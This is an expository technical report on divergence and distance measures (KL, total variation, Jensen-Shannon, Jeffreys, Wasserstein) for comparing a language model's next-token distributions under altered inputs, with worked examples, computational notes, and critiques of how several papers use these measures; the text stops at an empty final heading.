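# Measuring how a language model's predictions change with its input: Jensen-Shannon divergence, Wasserstein distance and related measures

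## Next-token distributions and the measures that compare them token by token

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. When the input changes, so do the probabilities. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks arrive at their outputs, use this to find out what a prediction depends on. They hide a word, swap it for another, delete a sentence or add a claim, and measure how much the probabilities change.

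That last step needs a rule for turning two sets of probabilities into one number. Statisticians have proposed many, but work on language models relies mostly on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, total variation (TV) and Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which all compare the two sets one token at a time. Wasserstein distance, which is used less often, also accounts for how much the tokens differ from one another.

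### Tokens, logits and softmax

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary, whose size varies widely. The models in *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić, 2026) have a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The five chat models in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) have vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000 tokens.

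For each token the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σₛ exp(z(s))

Here z(t) is the logit of token t, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. If three tokens have logits 2.08, 0 and 0, their exponentials are about 8, 1 and 1, which add up to 10, so the probabilities are about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Exponentials are always positive, so apart from rounding, no token gets a probability of exactly zero, which matters for KL.

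The full list of probabilities is the model's next-token distribution. Masked language models such as BERT, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, produce the same kind of list for a hidden position. This report uses the term "next-token distribution" for both.

### A reference run and a changed run

The basic experiment runs the same model twice. The reference run uses the original input and produces a next-token distribution p, and the changed run uses the altered input and produces a distribution q over the same vocabulary. A measure then summarizes the difference between p and q as one number.

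Yan and colleagues did this to find out whether chat models adapt their recommendations to hints about who the user is. They had GPT-4o write pairs of matched conversations. One version contained cues that people associate with a race, gender or age group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, and the other had neutral filler in the same places. Both ended with the same request for five movies. For each pair, the researchers computed one JSD between the chat model's distributions over the first token of its answer. In the high-JSD pairs they inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for more than 90% of the JSD, and these tokens were the opening fragments of titles associated with the group. A handful of the tens of thousands of tokens in the sum can therefore make up nearly all of it, so it helps to check which ones they are.

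Because the model's weights are the same in both runs, the gap comes only from the input and some numerical noise. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compares runs on identical inputs with and without a cache, which stores intermediate results so the model doesn't recompute them for every new token. In 16-bit arithmetic the two runs diverge systematically, even though they are mathematically equivalent. Before interpreting very small distances, a researcher should therefore measure the distance between two reference runs on the same input, under the settings in use, and treat anything of that size as noise.

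A longer text yields one distance per position, and these distances have to be combined. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which alters a model's internal activity instead of its input, holds the text fixed so that both runs predict the same positions, then takes either the mean or the maximum JSD. The two can differ greatly. If the JSD is 0.5 nats at one position out of a hundred and zero at the others, the maximum is 0.5 nats and the mean is 0.005 nats.

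One small invented case will serve for most of the arithmetic from here on. A model reads "From Marseille she took the train to the French capital," and has to predict the next token. Its vocabulary contains only Paris, Lyon and Party. The experimenter alters a single word, "capital", which is the ground-truth token, meaning the token that actually stands in the text at that position. One changed run replaces it with a mask token, a special symbol that marks a position as hidden. The other replaces it with a word drawn at random, which happens to be "birthday". Suppose the model produces these distributions:

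| Input | Paris | Lyon | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth input | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Masked input | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Random input | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

### What a single answer leaves out

A simpler measure is whether the model's most likely token has changed. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) includes this check as the k = 1 case of top-k overlap, the share of the k most likely tokens that two runs have in common. How easily the top token changes depends on its margin, which is its lead over the second most likely token.

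Two more invented cases show how misleading it can be to compare only the top answers. If Paris has 0.51 and Lyon 0.49 in the reference run, and the changed run reverses them, the top answer flips although only 2% of the probability has moved. If Paris instead falls from 0.9 to 0.55 and Lyon gains the difference, 35% of the probability has moved but the top answer is still Paris. *The Illusion of Equivalence* reports that, in practice, whether numerical drift led to a different token depended more on how close the model was to a tie than on how large the drift was.

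Another shortcut is to track the probability of the token that actually comes next. This at least registers gradual change, but it doesn't show how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. In the table, Paris drops from 0.8 to 0.1 under both alterations, so its log-probability falls by 2.08 whether Lyon or Party gains. The distribution can even change without affecting the score. If Paris stays at 0.4 while Lyon falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and Party rises from 0.1 to 0.5, 40% of the probability has moved but the score is the same.

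Researchers use these shortcuts because they take little computation, and sometimes because the full distribution is unavailable. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) measures how sensitive a model's answers are to the way a physics task is presented, using four renderings of each task. Its main score is the drop in log-probability. It also defines two other scores, the share of the six pairs of renderings that lead to different answers and the average JSD between the answer distributions. It uses JSD only as a check, because a distribution over open-ended answers has to be estimated from repeated sampling or a shortened list of likely tokens, and both add computation and error. A single next token doesn't have this problem, because the model computes the whole distribution anyway. The choice between whole-distribution and single-answer scores matters more when researchers copy activations between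 prompts.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

KL divergence is the average log ratio between two distributions, with the first distribution supplying the weights:

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ p(t) ln( p(t) / q(t) )

The unit is the nat with the natural logarithm and the bit with the base-2 logarithm. One nat is about 1.443 bits. For the ground-truth and masked inputs, Paris contributes 0.8 × ln 8 = 1.664, Lyon contributes 0.1 × ln(1/8) = −0.208 and Party contributes nothing, for a total of 1.456 nats. A single token can contribute a negative amount, as Lyon does here, but the sum is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

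The KL divergence is the extra loss, on average, that a forecaster incurs by using the masked run's distribution instead of the reference distribution p, when tokens are drawn from p. Suppose the loss is −ln q(t) when token t comes up, where q(t) is the probability the forecaster gave it, so confident mistakes produce large losses. In the example, the average loss is 0.639 nats for a forecaster who uses p and 2.095 nats for one who uses the masked run's distribution. *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (Mirzanejad, 2026) uses KL this way to measure how much a model's predictions worsen when it can attend to only a few earlier positions in a long text. This doesn't require knowing the correct answer, because the predictions are compared with those of the reference run.

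KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, so a KL value is ambiguous unless the paper states its direction. Mirzanejad puts the reference distribution first, which is the natural order for measuring what the changed run loses.

KL also doesn't measure whether a change was for the better. The clearest evidence comes from comparing models rather than inputs. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) computed the KL divergence of 28 compressed versions of a language model from the original. Across all 28, versions with higher KL tended to have lower benchmark scores (a rank correlation of −0.72), but among the 17 closest to the original, the correlation was 0.00. In that group, KL did correlate, at +0.94, with the number of questions that had changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Gains and losses roughly cancelled, so these changes had little effect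 on the scores. The same limitation applies to altered inputs, since deleting a misleading sentence and deleting a crucial one can produce the same KL.

### Total variation

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(p,q) = ½ Σₜ |p(t) − q(t)|

Total variation distance (TV) runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Between the ground-truth and masked inputs, 0.7 of the probability moves from Paris to Lyon, so TV is 0.7. Some authors leave out the factor of one half, which doubles the value. *On the Jensen–Shannon Divergence and the Variation Distance for Categorical Probability Distributions* (Corander, Remes and Koski, 2021) leaves it out, so its variation distance goes up to 2.

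TV also measures how well a guesser can identify the input from one sampled token. A fair coin flip chooses between the two inputs, the model samples one token, and the guesser, who sees only that token, has to name the input. The best strategy is to pick the input that makes the token more likely, and it fails with probability (1 − TV)/2, which is 15% in the example.

Pinsker's inequality connects TV to KL. With KL in nats,

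TV(p,q) ≤ √( KL(p‖q) / 2 )

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.853, which is above 0.7. The inequality means that a small KL guarantees a small TV, but KL can be enormous even when TV is small.

Mirzanejad uses Pinsker's inequality to determine when a small KL guarantees that the top token has not changed. Let m be the top token's lead in probability over the runner-up in the reference run. If KL(p‖q) is below m²/2, the top token must be the same in both runs. For another token to catch up, the top token's loss and the other token's gain must add up to at least m. Both changes count towards the sum of absolute differences, which is twice TV. By Pinsker's inequality, that sum is at most √(2·KL), which is less than m. In the ground-truth run Paris leads by 0.7, so any KL below 0.245 nats leaves Paris on top. With a lead of 0.02 the threshold falls to 0.0002 nats, which is of little use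 if numerical noise is close to that size. A KL above the threshold does not mean that the top token has changed.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

JSD compares each distribution with the midpoint between them instead of comparing them directly. The midpoint m gives every token the average of its two probabilities, m(t) = ½(p(t) + q(t)), and

JSD(p,q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The midpoint between the distributions for the ground-truth and masked inputs is (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). Both KL terms are 0.310 nats, so JSD is also 0.310 nats, or 0.447 bits. Swapping p and q gives the same JSD.

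The measure is usually credited to Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, though Corander and colleagues trace it to Sibson's 1969 work, which called it the "information radius". It appealed to Lin partly because it stays defined when one distribution gives zero probability to an outcome to which the other gives a positive probability, whereas KL is infinite in that case.

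JSD also has an upper bound, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.693 in nats and exactly 1 in bits. The midpoint m gives each token at least half the probability that p gives it, so the ratio p(t)/m(t) is never more than 2 and its logarithm is never more than ln 2. KL(p‖m) is an average of these logarithms, so it cannot exceed ln 2 either. The same is true of KL(q‖m), and therefore of JSD, which is the average of the two. Two distributions reach the bound only if no token has nonzero probability under both. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) computes JSD in nats, so a value of 0.6 there is about 87% of the maximum, whereas 0.6 bits would be 60%.

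JSD is never more than half the KL divergence. Corander and colleagues give an identity from which this follows at once:

JSD(p,q) = ½ KL(p‖q) − KL(m‖q)

The last term is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and dropping it gives JSD(p,q) ≤ ½ KL(p‖q). In the example, half the KL is 0.728 and the subtracted term is 0.418, and their difference is the JSD, 0.310. *Focus on the Core* (2026) uses this inequality in a proof about diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. The proof uses the inequality to turn a bound on KL into a bound on how far the prediction at one position can shift when the model fills in others.

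Bounds in terms of TV exist too. Rewritten for the version of TV with the factor of one half, two results in Corander and colleagues become

½ TV² ≤ JSD ≤ ln 2 × TV

with JSD in nats. For a TV of 0.7 this allows a JSD anywhere between 0.245 and 0.485. So the two measures cannot drift arbitrarily far apart, but the range is wide enough for them to disagree about which of two changes is larger.

#### JSD as information about the input

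JSD can be interpreted through the guessing game, in which a fair coin selects the input and the model samples one token. The coin flip holds one bit of information, and JSD, in bits, is how much of that bit the sampled token reveals on average. In information theory, this is the mutual information between the selected input and the sampled token.

This follows from writing JSD in terms of entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, H(p) = −Σₜ p(t) log p(t):

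JSD(p,q) = H(m) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

H(m) is the uncertainty about the token for someone who does not know how the coin fell, and the other two terms together give the average uncertainty for someone who does. For the ground-truth and masked inputs, these are 1.369 and 0.922 bits, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.447 bits. In *DISCO*, Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) prove the same identity for many sources. Their sources are different models answering the same question, and they use the identity to select the test questions that reveal most about which model is answering. The identity also holds when the sources are different inputs to one model.

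#### The square root is a distance

In mathematics, a distance must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going directly from A to C is never longer than going through B. The square root of JSD, known as the Jensen-Shannon distance, satisfies this inequality, but JSD itself does not (Endres and Schindelin, 2003, *A new metric for probability distributions*). Okamura (2025), in *Metrization of Powers of the Jensen–Shannon Divergence*, proved that no power of JSD above one half satisfies the inequality.

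A two-outcome example shows that JSD violates the triangle inequality, which requires the direct distance between two distributions to be no greater than the total distance through a third. Let the first outcome have probability 0.1 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.3 in C. The JSD from A to B plus the JSD from B to C is 0.017 nats, but the JSD from A to C is 0.032. In *Turning K-L divergence into a metric*, Cook takes the square root of JSD for the same three distributions and gets 0.1817 through B and 0.180 directly, which satisfies the inequality. Adding the KL divergences in both directions does not produce a distance either, since Cook gets 0.135 through B and 0.270 directly.

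The triangle inequality matters when an experiment has more than two conditions. Suppose an original input, a masked one and a randomly altered one each produce a distribution. The Jensen-Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) between any two of these distributions is at most the sum of the other two distances, so a researcher can cluster or map the conditions without contradictions. TV satisfies the same inequality without a square root.

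The distance between two distributions can be small simply because both are nearly flat. Rochkoulets and colleagues trained groups of masked language models, some on English text and some on DNA, and compared the models within each group by Jensen-Shannon distance. The DNA models were as close to each other as the text models were, but they were spreading their probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. When the researchers kept only the most probable tokens, the distance between the DNA models grew, while the distance between the text models barely changed. An altered input will also produce a small distance if the model is very uncertain both before and after the change.

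### Rare tokens and the explosion of KL

The practical difference between KL and JSD is largest for tokens that are plausible in one run and almost impossible in the other. Suppose a token has probability 0.1 in the reference run and 0.000001 in the changed run. It contributes 0.1 × ln(100,000), or about 1.15 nats, to KL(p‖q) and about 0.035 nats to JSD. Lowering the second probability to 10⁻¹² hardly affects what the model will write, but it raises the contribution to KL to 2.53 nats. The contribution to JSD stays at about 0.035 nats because the average of the two probabilities cannot fall below 0.05.

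The direction of KL matters here. In the first of these cases, if one other token holds all the remaining probability, KL(p‖q) is 1.06 nats, about ten times KL(q‖p), which is 0.105 nats. TV is 0.1 and JSD is 0.036 nats.

Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so KL between two runs of a language model stays finite, but it can still be very large because some probabilities may be as small as one in a trillion. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares a small trained network with a formula meant to predict its outputs, and finds that KL is the most sensitive of its three measures, while TV and agreement on the top token change more gradually. In the hardest settings, KL was large, but the network and the formula still had the same top token in the vast majority of positions.

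Yan and colleagues chose JSD for this reason, since the first token of a film title may have substantial probability after one conversation and almost none after the other. They used JSD to rank a model's layers by how much each one carried the effect of the cues. When they repeated the ranking with TV or a symmetrised KL, 7 to 9 of the top 10 layers stayed the same. This suggests that rankings of averages over many samples depend only modestly on the measure, but it is weaker evidence about a single comparison, where one rare token can decide the result.

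KL's sensitivity is useful for testing whether a change in the input has ruled out an answer that used to be possible, because this requires a measure that clearly distinguishes "unlikely" from "practically excluded".

### Jeffreys divergence under the name of JSD

There is another way to make KL symmetric, which is to average its two directions:

J(p,q) = ½ KL(p‖q) + ½ KL(q‖p)

This is the Jeffreys divergence, or symmetrised KL. Many researchers, including Corander and colleagues, add the two directions without halving the sum. It doesn't use a midpoint, so it can grow without limit, as KL can.

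Some papers call this formula the Jensen-Shannon divergence. One example is *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which presents MaRCo, a system that rewrites offensive sentences. MaRCo masks each token in turn and has two models predict what belongs there, one trained further on toxic comments and the other on harmless ones. It marks the token for possible replacement when the two predictions differ strongly. The paper calls this measure of difference JSD, "a symmetric form of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence", but gives the formula for the Jeffreys divergence.

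*Inequalities between the Jenson-Shannon and Jeffreys divergences* (Crooks, 2008) shows that JSD is at most a quarter of J, and that J can be arbitrarily large for any given value of JSD. Between the ground-truth and masked inputs, J is 1.456 nats and JSD is 0.310 nats. For the pair with the one-in-a-million token, J is 0.58 nats, about 16 times the JSD of 0.036 nats.

Because the factor varies, the mislabelling can reverse how two pairs of distributions rank. A plain shift from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.7) has a larger JSD than that last pair, 0.082 against 0.036, but a smaller J, 0.34 against 0.58. A system that marks tokens above a threshold, as MaRCo does, could mark different ones depending on which formula its code uses.

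Readers can sometimes catch the error from the numbers, since any "JSD" above 0.693 nats (1 bit) must be some other measure. This test fails when the values are small or when a paper rescales its distances. MaRCo, for example, divides them by their mean, so the limit no longer applies to the reported values. The only reliable check is to look in the formula for the midpoint, which is the average of the two distributions.

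### Three inputs at equal distances

Comparing the random input with either of the other two gives the same values as the comparison of the ground-truth and masked inputs above. Every pair of distributions in the table has a TV of 0.7, a JSD of 0.310 nats (0.447 bits), a Jensen-Shannon distance of 0.557 and a KL of 1.456 nats in either direction.

With the mask in place, the model still predicted a French city, though the wrong one, whereas with the random word it predicted something that was not a place. Most people would call the second change larger, but none of the three measures reflects this.

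Choosing another measure of the same type would not help. Corander and colleagues place KL, TV and JSD in a single family, the φ-divergences, which all have the form

D(p,q) = Σₜ q(t) φ( p(t) / q(t) )

for some convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. For KL, φ(x) is x ln x, and for TV it is ½|x − 1|. Each token's contribution depends on its own two probabilities and on nothing else, and the sum is the same in whatever order one adds the terms. Exchange the labels Lyon and Party in both distributions and the result is identical. Nothing in a list of probabilities records that Lyon is closer to Paris than Party is. That information has to come from outside, as a price for moving probability from one token to another, and Wasserstein distance is the measure that makes use of it.

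## Wasserstein distance and the cost of moving probability between tokens

The Wasserstein distance is the lowest total cost of moving probability between tokens to turn one next-token distribution into another. The researcher chooses the cost for each pair of tokens. If the cost is low between Paris and Lyon and high between Paris and Party, the masked input and the random input are at different distances from the original, although they are at the same distance under KL, TV and JSD. Many authors call the measure the earth mover's distance, and it comes from a branch of mathematics called optimal transport.

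### Transport plans

A transport plan is a table T whose entry T(i,j) is the amount of probability that moves from token i to token j. The entry T(i,i) is the amount that stays at token i. No entry can be negative. Row i must add up to token i's probability in p, and column j must add up to token j's probability in q. The plan doesn't describe anything that happens inside the model.

The token cost c(i,j) is the price of moving one unit of probability from i to j, and it is normally zero when i and j are the same token. Multiplying each amount by its price and adding up gives the cost of a plan. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

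W(p,q) = min over T of Σᵢ Σⱼ T(i,j) c(i,j)

The "1" means that the prices enter the sum as they are. Other versions raise them to a power first.

Suppose that moving probability between Paris and Lyon costs 0.2 per unit, and that moving it between Party and either city costs 1. The cheapest plan from the ground-truth input to the masked input is then:

| From / to | Paris | Lyon | Party | Total |
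|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lyon | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Party | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 |

Only the 0.7 moved from Paris to Lyon has a cost, so the distance is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. No plan has a lower total cost, because Lyon has to gain 0.7 and moving probability there from another token costs at least 0.2 per unit. For the random input, Party has to gain 0.7 and moving probability there from any other token costs 1 per unit, so the distance is 0.7, five times as large.

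Other plans are valid but have a higher transport cost than necessary. One sets T(i,j) = p(i) q(j), which spreads each token's probability over all the destinations in proportion to q. Its cost between the ground-truth and masked inputs is 0.31, partly because it moves some of Paris's probability to Party and some of Party's to Lyon.

The costs the researcher chose determine how the two changes rank. If they had set the cost of moving probability between Paris and Lyon at 0.5, the Wasserstein distance to the masked input would have been 0.35. The researcher assumed that Lyon is closer to Paris than Party is, and the calculation can't confirm that assumption.

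### Three cases with a direct formula

If moving probability between any two different tokens costs 1, the Wasserstein distance equals TV. The lowest-cost plan leaves in place the probability that the two distributions have in common and moves the rest, and TV measures the amount moved. *PLOT* (Zhu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses this cost as the default, to be replaced when information about how tokens relate is available.

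The same reasoning limits how far the Wasserstein distance can depart from TV. A share of probability equal to TV has to move, and each unit pays at least the lowest price and at most the highest, so

lowest price × TV ≤ W ≤ highest price × TV

where the lowest price is the lowest between two different tokens. Dividing W by TV therefore gives the average price paid per unit moved, which is 0.2 for the masked input and 1 for the random one. Reporting both numbers separates how much probability moved from how far it went. The upper limit also means that a rare token can't inflate the result as it can inflate KL. If a token falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the change adds at most a millionth of the highest price. The drawback is that Wasserstein distance, like TV, barely separates an unlikely answer from one that the model has practically excluded.

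A second shortcut applies when one of the distributions puts all its probability on a single token. Everything then has to go to that token, so there is only one possible plan and nothing to optimize. With a as the target token, the distance is the average price of reaching it:

W(p,a) = Σₜ p(t) c(t,a)

If the target is Paris, the distance is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.12 for the ground-truth input, 0.26 for the masked input and 0.82 for the random input. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) use the distance to a chosen answer to measure whether added text moves a model's predictions towards that answer.

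The third case is a set of answers on a number line, where the price is the gap between two positions. Let F_p(x) be the total probability that p gives to positions up to and including x. Then

W(p,q) = Σᵢ |F_p(xᵢ) − F_q(xᵢ)| × (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)

with the positions in increasing order. This is the area between the two cumulative distributions. It works because F_p(xᵢ) − F_q(xᵢ) is the net amount of probability that has to cross the gap between xᵢ and the next position. Suppose a model rates a film, and its probability is split evenly between three and four stars in the reference run and between four and five stars in the changed run. Half the probability has to cross the gap from three to four, and half has to cross from four to five, so the distance is one star. TV is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the half that started on three stars had ended up on one star instead of five and the rest had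 stayed on four.

Tokens rarely fit on a line. Even the three distances in the Paris example don't, since no point on a line is exactly 1 away from two points that are 0.2 apart. Zhu and colleagues place tokens on a line anyway so that they can use the fast formula. Every token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned to represent it, and they position each token by the length of this vector. They use the resulting distance as an extra training loss that pushes a model towards preferred responses. In one of their tests, adding it cut the success rate of a type of automated attack from 25.75% to 16.92%. But two vectors of equal length can point in opposite directions, so moving probability between two unrelated tokens may add nothing to the distance. The loss can still help training, but the distance would mislead a researcher who wants to interpret it.

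### Prices from embeddings, spelling and scales

A more direct way to use embeddings is to take the distance between the vectors themselves. *Geometry-Aware Decoding with Wasserstein-Regularized Truncation and Mass Penalties for Large Language Models* (2026) does this in a method for discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. The paper argues that tokens with similar roles tend to have nearby embeddings, so moving probability between them should add little to the Wasserstein distance. The method first rescales the coordinates so that those with a large spread don't dominate, then scales every vector to length one and takes the straight-line distance.

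For answers in words, Nguyen and colleagues use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The Wasserstein distance satisfies the triangle inequality if the distances between tokens do. Straight-line distance always satisfies it but cosine distance doesn't always, which matters when an experiment has several conditions. For example, take three unit vectors in a plane, each 45 degrees from the next. The cosine distance is 0.29 between adjacent vectors and 1 between the first and last, which is more than the two shorter distances combined. The straight-line distances are 0.77 and 1.41, which satisfy the inequality.

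Edit distance needs no embeddings. It counts the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another, so "cat" and "cats" are 1 apart. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its weakness with the words Paris, Lyon and Party. Changing Paris to Party takes two substitutions, while changing it to Lyon takes five edits, even though Lyon is closer in meaning. In the running example, the masked input would be at a distance of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 and the random input at 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, which reverses their order. Edit distance makes sense for questions about spelling, such as whether a typo in the input leads to a typo in the output.

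For numerical answers, the cost can be based on the difference between the numbers. Nguyen and colleagues ask models to rate films from 0 to 9 and define the cost as the difference between two ratings divided by 9, so moving from 7 to 9 has a cost of 0.22 and moving from 3 to 9 has a cost of 0.67. This assumes that all steps on the scale are equally large. Their formula also assigns zero cost to moves between ratings and other tokens, so a model that stops giving ratings and starts its answer with "Sorry" would be at distance zero from any rating. Anyone using such a cost should first check how much probability the model gives to ratings.

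### Exact solutions, Sinkhorn's algorithm and the top k tokens

Finding the plan with the lowest total cost is a linear programme: the total cost and the constraints are sums of the plan's unknown entries multiplied by fixed numbers. Standard solvers find the exact answer, but the problem is large. A vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, roughly that of Qwen2 7B, gives a table of about 23 billion costs, which takes 92 gigabytes to store at four bytes each. The time for an exact solution grows roughly with the cube of the vocabulary size, whereas JSD needs a single pass over the 152,000 tokens.

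Sinkhorn's algorithm gives an approximate answer with much simpler arithmetic. It solves a smoothed version of the problem, which minimizes

Σᵢ Σⱼ T(i,j) c(i,j) − ε H(T)

where H(T) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ T(i,j) ln T(i,j) is the entropy of the plan and ε is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The entropy term favours plans that spread probability over many routes. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Turn each price into a weight, exp(−c(i,j)/ε), so that cheap routes get large weights.
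2. Multiply each row of the table by whatever number makes it add up to p(i).
3. Multiply each column by whatever number makes it add up to q(j). This disturbs the row totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rows and columns are both close enough, then multiply the entries by their prices and add up.

In the example with ε = 1, going from the ground-truth input to the masked one, the first pass over the rows leaves column totals of 0.424, 0.366 and 0.209, when they should be 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Correcting the columns leaves row totals of 0.804, 0.117 and 0.079, already near the required 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and further rounds remove the remaining error.

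However, the resulting plan costs 0.265, almost twice the exact distance of 0.14. With ε = 0.1, the cost is 0.140. As ε grows, the plan approaches the wasteful one that costs 0.31. So ε should be small compared with the differences between prices. But a very small ε requires more rounds, and the weights can become too small for the computer to represent unless the program works with their logarithms. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses a smoothing parameter λ that works the other way round, so the result approaches the exact distance as λ grows.

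Smoothing also gives identical distributions a distance above zero, as *WASD* (2026) points out. With ε = 1, the ground-truth distribution is at a distance of 0.160 from itself, more than its exact distance of 0.14 to the masked input. A common correction, the Sinkhorn divergence, subtracts half of each distribution's smoothed distance to itself. This makes the distance between identical distributions zero again, but the corrected distance to the masked input is 0.105, still not the exact value. *Computational Optimal Transport* (Peyré and Cuturi, 2018) covers both the exact solvers and the smoothed methods.

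Sinkhorn's algorithm still needs the whole table of distances between tokens, so on a full vocabulary it runs into the same memory problem. The usual solution is to keep only the k most likely tokens of each distribution. Li and colleagues consider values of k between 100 and 500, which reduces the table from 23 billion entries to between 10,000 and 250,000. Even then, they estimate that the calculation takes orders of magnitude more work than JSD. The researcher also has to choose k and the number of rounds as well as ε.

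The restriction can distort the result more when it leaves out more probability. If the researcher rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and the costs of moving probability between tokens satisfy the triangle inequality, the error is at most the sum of the two runs' omitted shares times the highest cost. Suppose keeping only the top tokens leaves out 1% of the probability in the reference run and 5% in a flatter changed run, and the highest cost is 1. The error could then reach 0.06, over 40% of the 0.14 in the example. A study that uses the restriction should therefore report the omitted share for both runs.

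### Token IDs and sorted probabilities

Because the one-dimensional formula is so fast, it is tempting to apply it to tokens directly. Two coding errors come from this.

The first is to use token IDs as positions. A tokenizer gives every token a number, and if a program treats these numbers as points on a line, moving probability between two tokens adds more to the distance when their numbers are further apart. If Paris, Lyon and Party have the IDs 1, 2 and 3, the masked input is at a distance of 0.7 and the random input at 1.4. Swapping the IDs of Lyon and Party swaps the two distances, although the model's predictions are the same. In a real vocabulary the IDs of two cities may be tens of thousands apart, so the distance is a large number with no useful meaning.

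In *Beyond Entropy*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) may have used token IDs to set the distances between tokens in one of their comparisons. They describe Wasserstein distance as needing the "distance between token indices" and object that this is often meaningless. Their method trains a model on maths problems but updates it only at the 10% of positions where its distribution differs most from the average over several attempts. The trained model solved 66.2% of the test problems at the first attempt when they selected the positions by JSD, 60.9% with Wasserstein distance, 58.6% with KL and 63.7% with positions chosen at random. If the distances did come from token IDs, the low score is little evidence of how Wasserstein distance would perform with sensible ones. But the IDs can't be the whole explanation for scores below random choice, because KL doesn't use distances between tokens and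 did even worse.

The second error is to treat the probabilities as the data. Library functions for the one-dimensional distance usually take a list of values and, optionally, a weight for each. If a programmer passes in the two lists of probabilities without positions, the function compares the sorted lists, largest with largest and so on down, and ignores which token has which probability. In the example, all three distributions consist of the values 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so every distance is zero, even though 70% of the probability has moved.

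Two quick tests catch both mistakes. Renumbering the tokens the same way in both distributions, and in any table of distances between tokens, shouldn't change the Wasserstein distance. If it does, the program is using token IDs as positions. Shuffling the probabilities in only one distribution should normally change the Wasserstein distance. If it never does, the program is comparing sorted probabilities.

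### Sorting on purpose: Universal Logit Distillation

Researchers sort the probabilities deliberately in one setting, knowledge distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". If the two have different vocabularies, KL can't compare their predictions, because there is no list of shared tokens to sum over. *Towards Cross-Tokenizer Distillation* (Boizard, El Haddad and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Universal Logit Distillation loss for this case. The loss pads the smaller vocabulary with zeros, sorts both sets of probabilities from high to low and adds up the absolute differences. From this, the student learns how confident the teacher is and how it divides the remaining probability, but not which tokens the probability belongs to. It learns about the tokens from the ordinary training loss on the teacher's written answers.

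They derive the formula from optimal transport by setting every transport cost to 1, but the derivation fails because their proof assigns a cost of 1 even to leaving probability on the same token. Every transport plan then has a total cost of exactly 1, so the distance between any two distributions is also 1. The sorted formula actually gives the smallest sum of absolute differences that any one-to-one pairing of the two vocabularies could produce. This sum is a reasonable way to compare the shapes of two distributions, but it isn't a distance between next-token distributions in the sense needed here.

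Using it as a training signal raised the average score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, from 72.0 to 74.3 across six pairs of teacher and student, compared with training on the teacher's text alone. Le, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *COT2ALIGN*, object that the method cuts the two token sequences to the same length and compares them position by position, so it may pair tokens that play different roles in the answer.

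Boizard and colleagues also tested whether costs based on how much two tokens differ would do better. They solved the transport problem with edit distance as the cost, and again with the distance between embeddings, using 5,000 SQuAD examples and a Llama teacher. The scores are F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100.

| Student | Token cost | F1 | Training time |
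|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | None (sorted values) | 69.56 | 64 minutes |
| Pythia 410M | Edit distance | 69.32 | 172 minutes |
| Pythia 410M | Embedding distance | 69.61 | 203 minutes |
| Bloomz 560M | None (sorted values) | 72.11 | 59 minutes |
| Bloomz 560M | Edit distance | 72.08 | 221 minutes |
| Bloomz 560M | Embedding distance | 72.37 | 265 minutes |

Neither cost gave a consistent improvement, and training took 2.7 to 4.5 times as long. The answers averaged only about four tokens, and longer ones would not have fit in the processors' 80 gigabytes of memory.

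This is weak evidence against token costs in general. The embedding distances were crude because the two models share no embeddings. The researchers had to match each token to the most similarly spelled entry in a third set of word vectors, so spelling also influenced the costs. The student also learned from the teacher's text, which could make up for poorly chosen costs. A researcher who uses the distance as a measurement has no second signal to compensate for them.

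### Whether tokens have a meaningful distance

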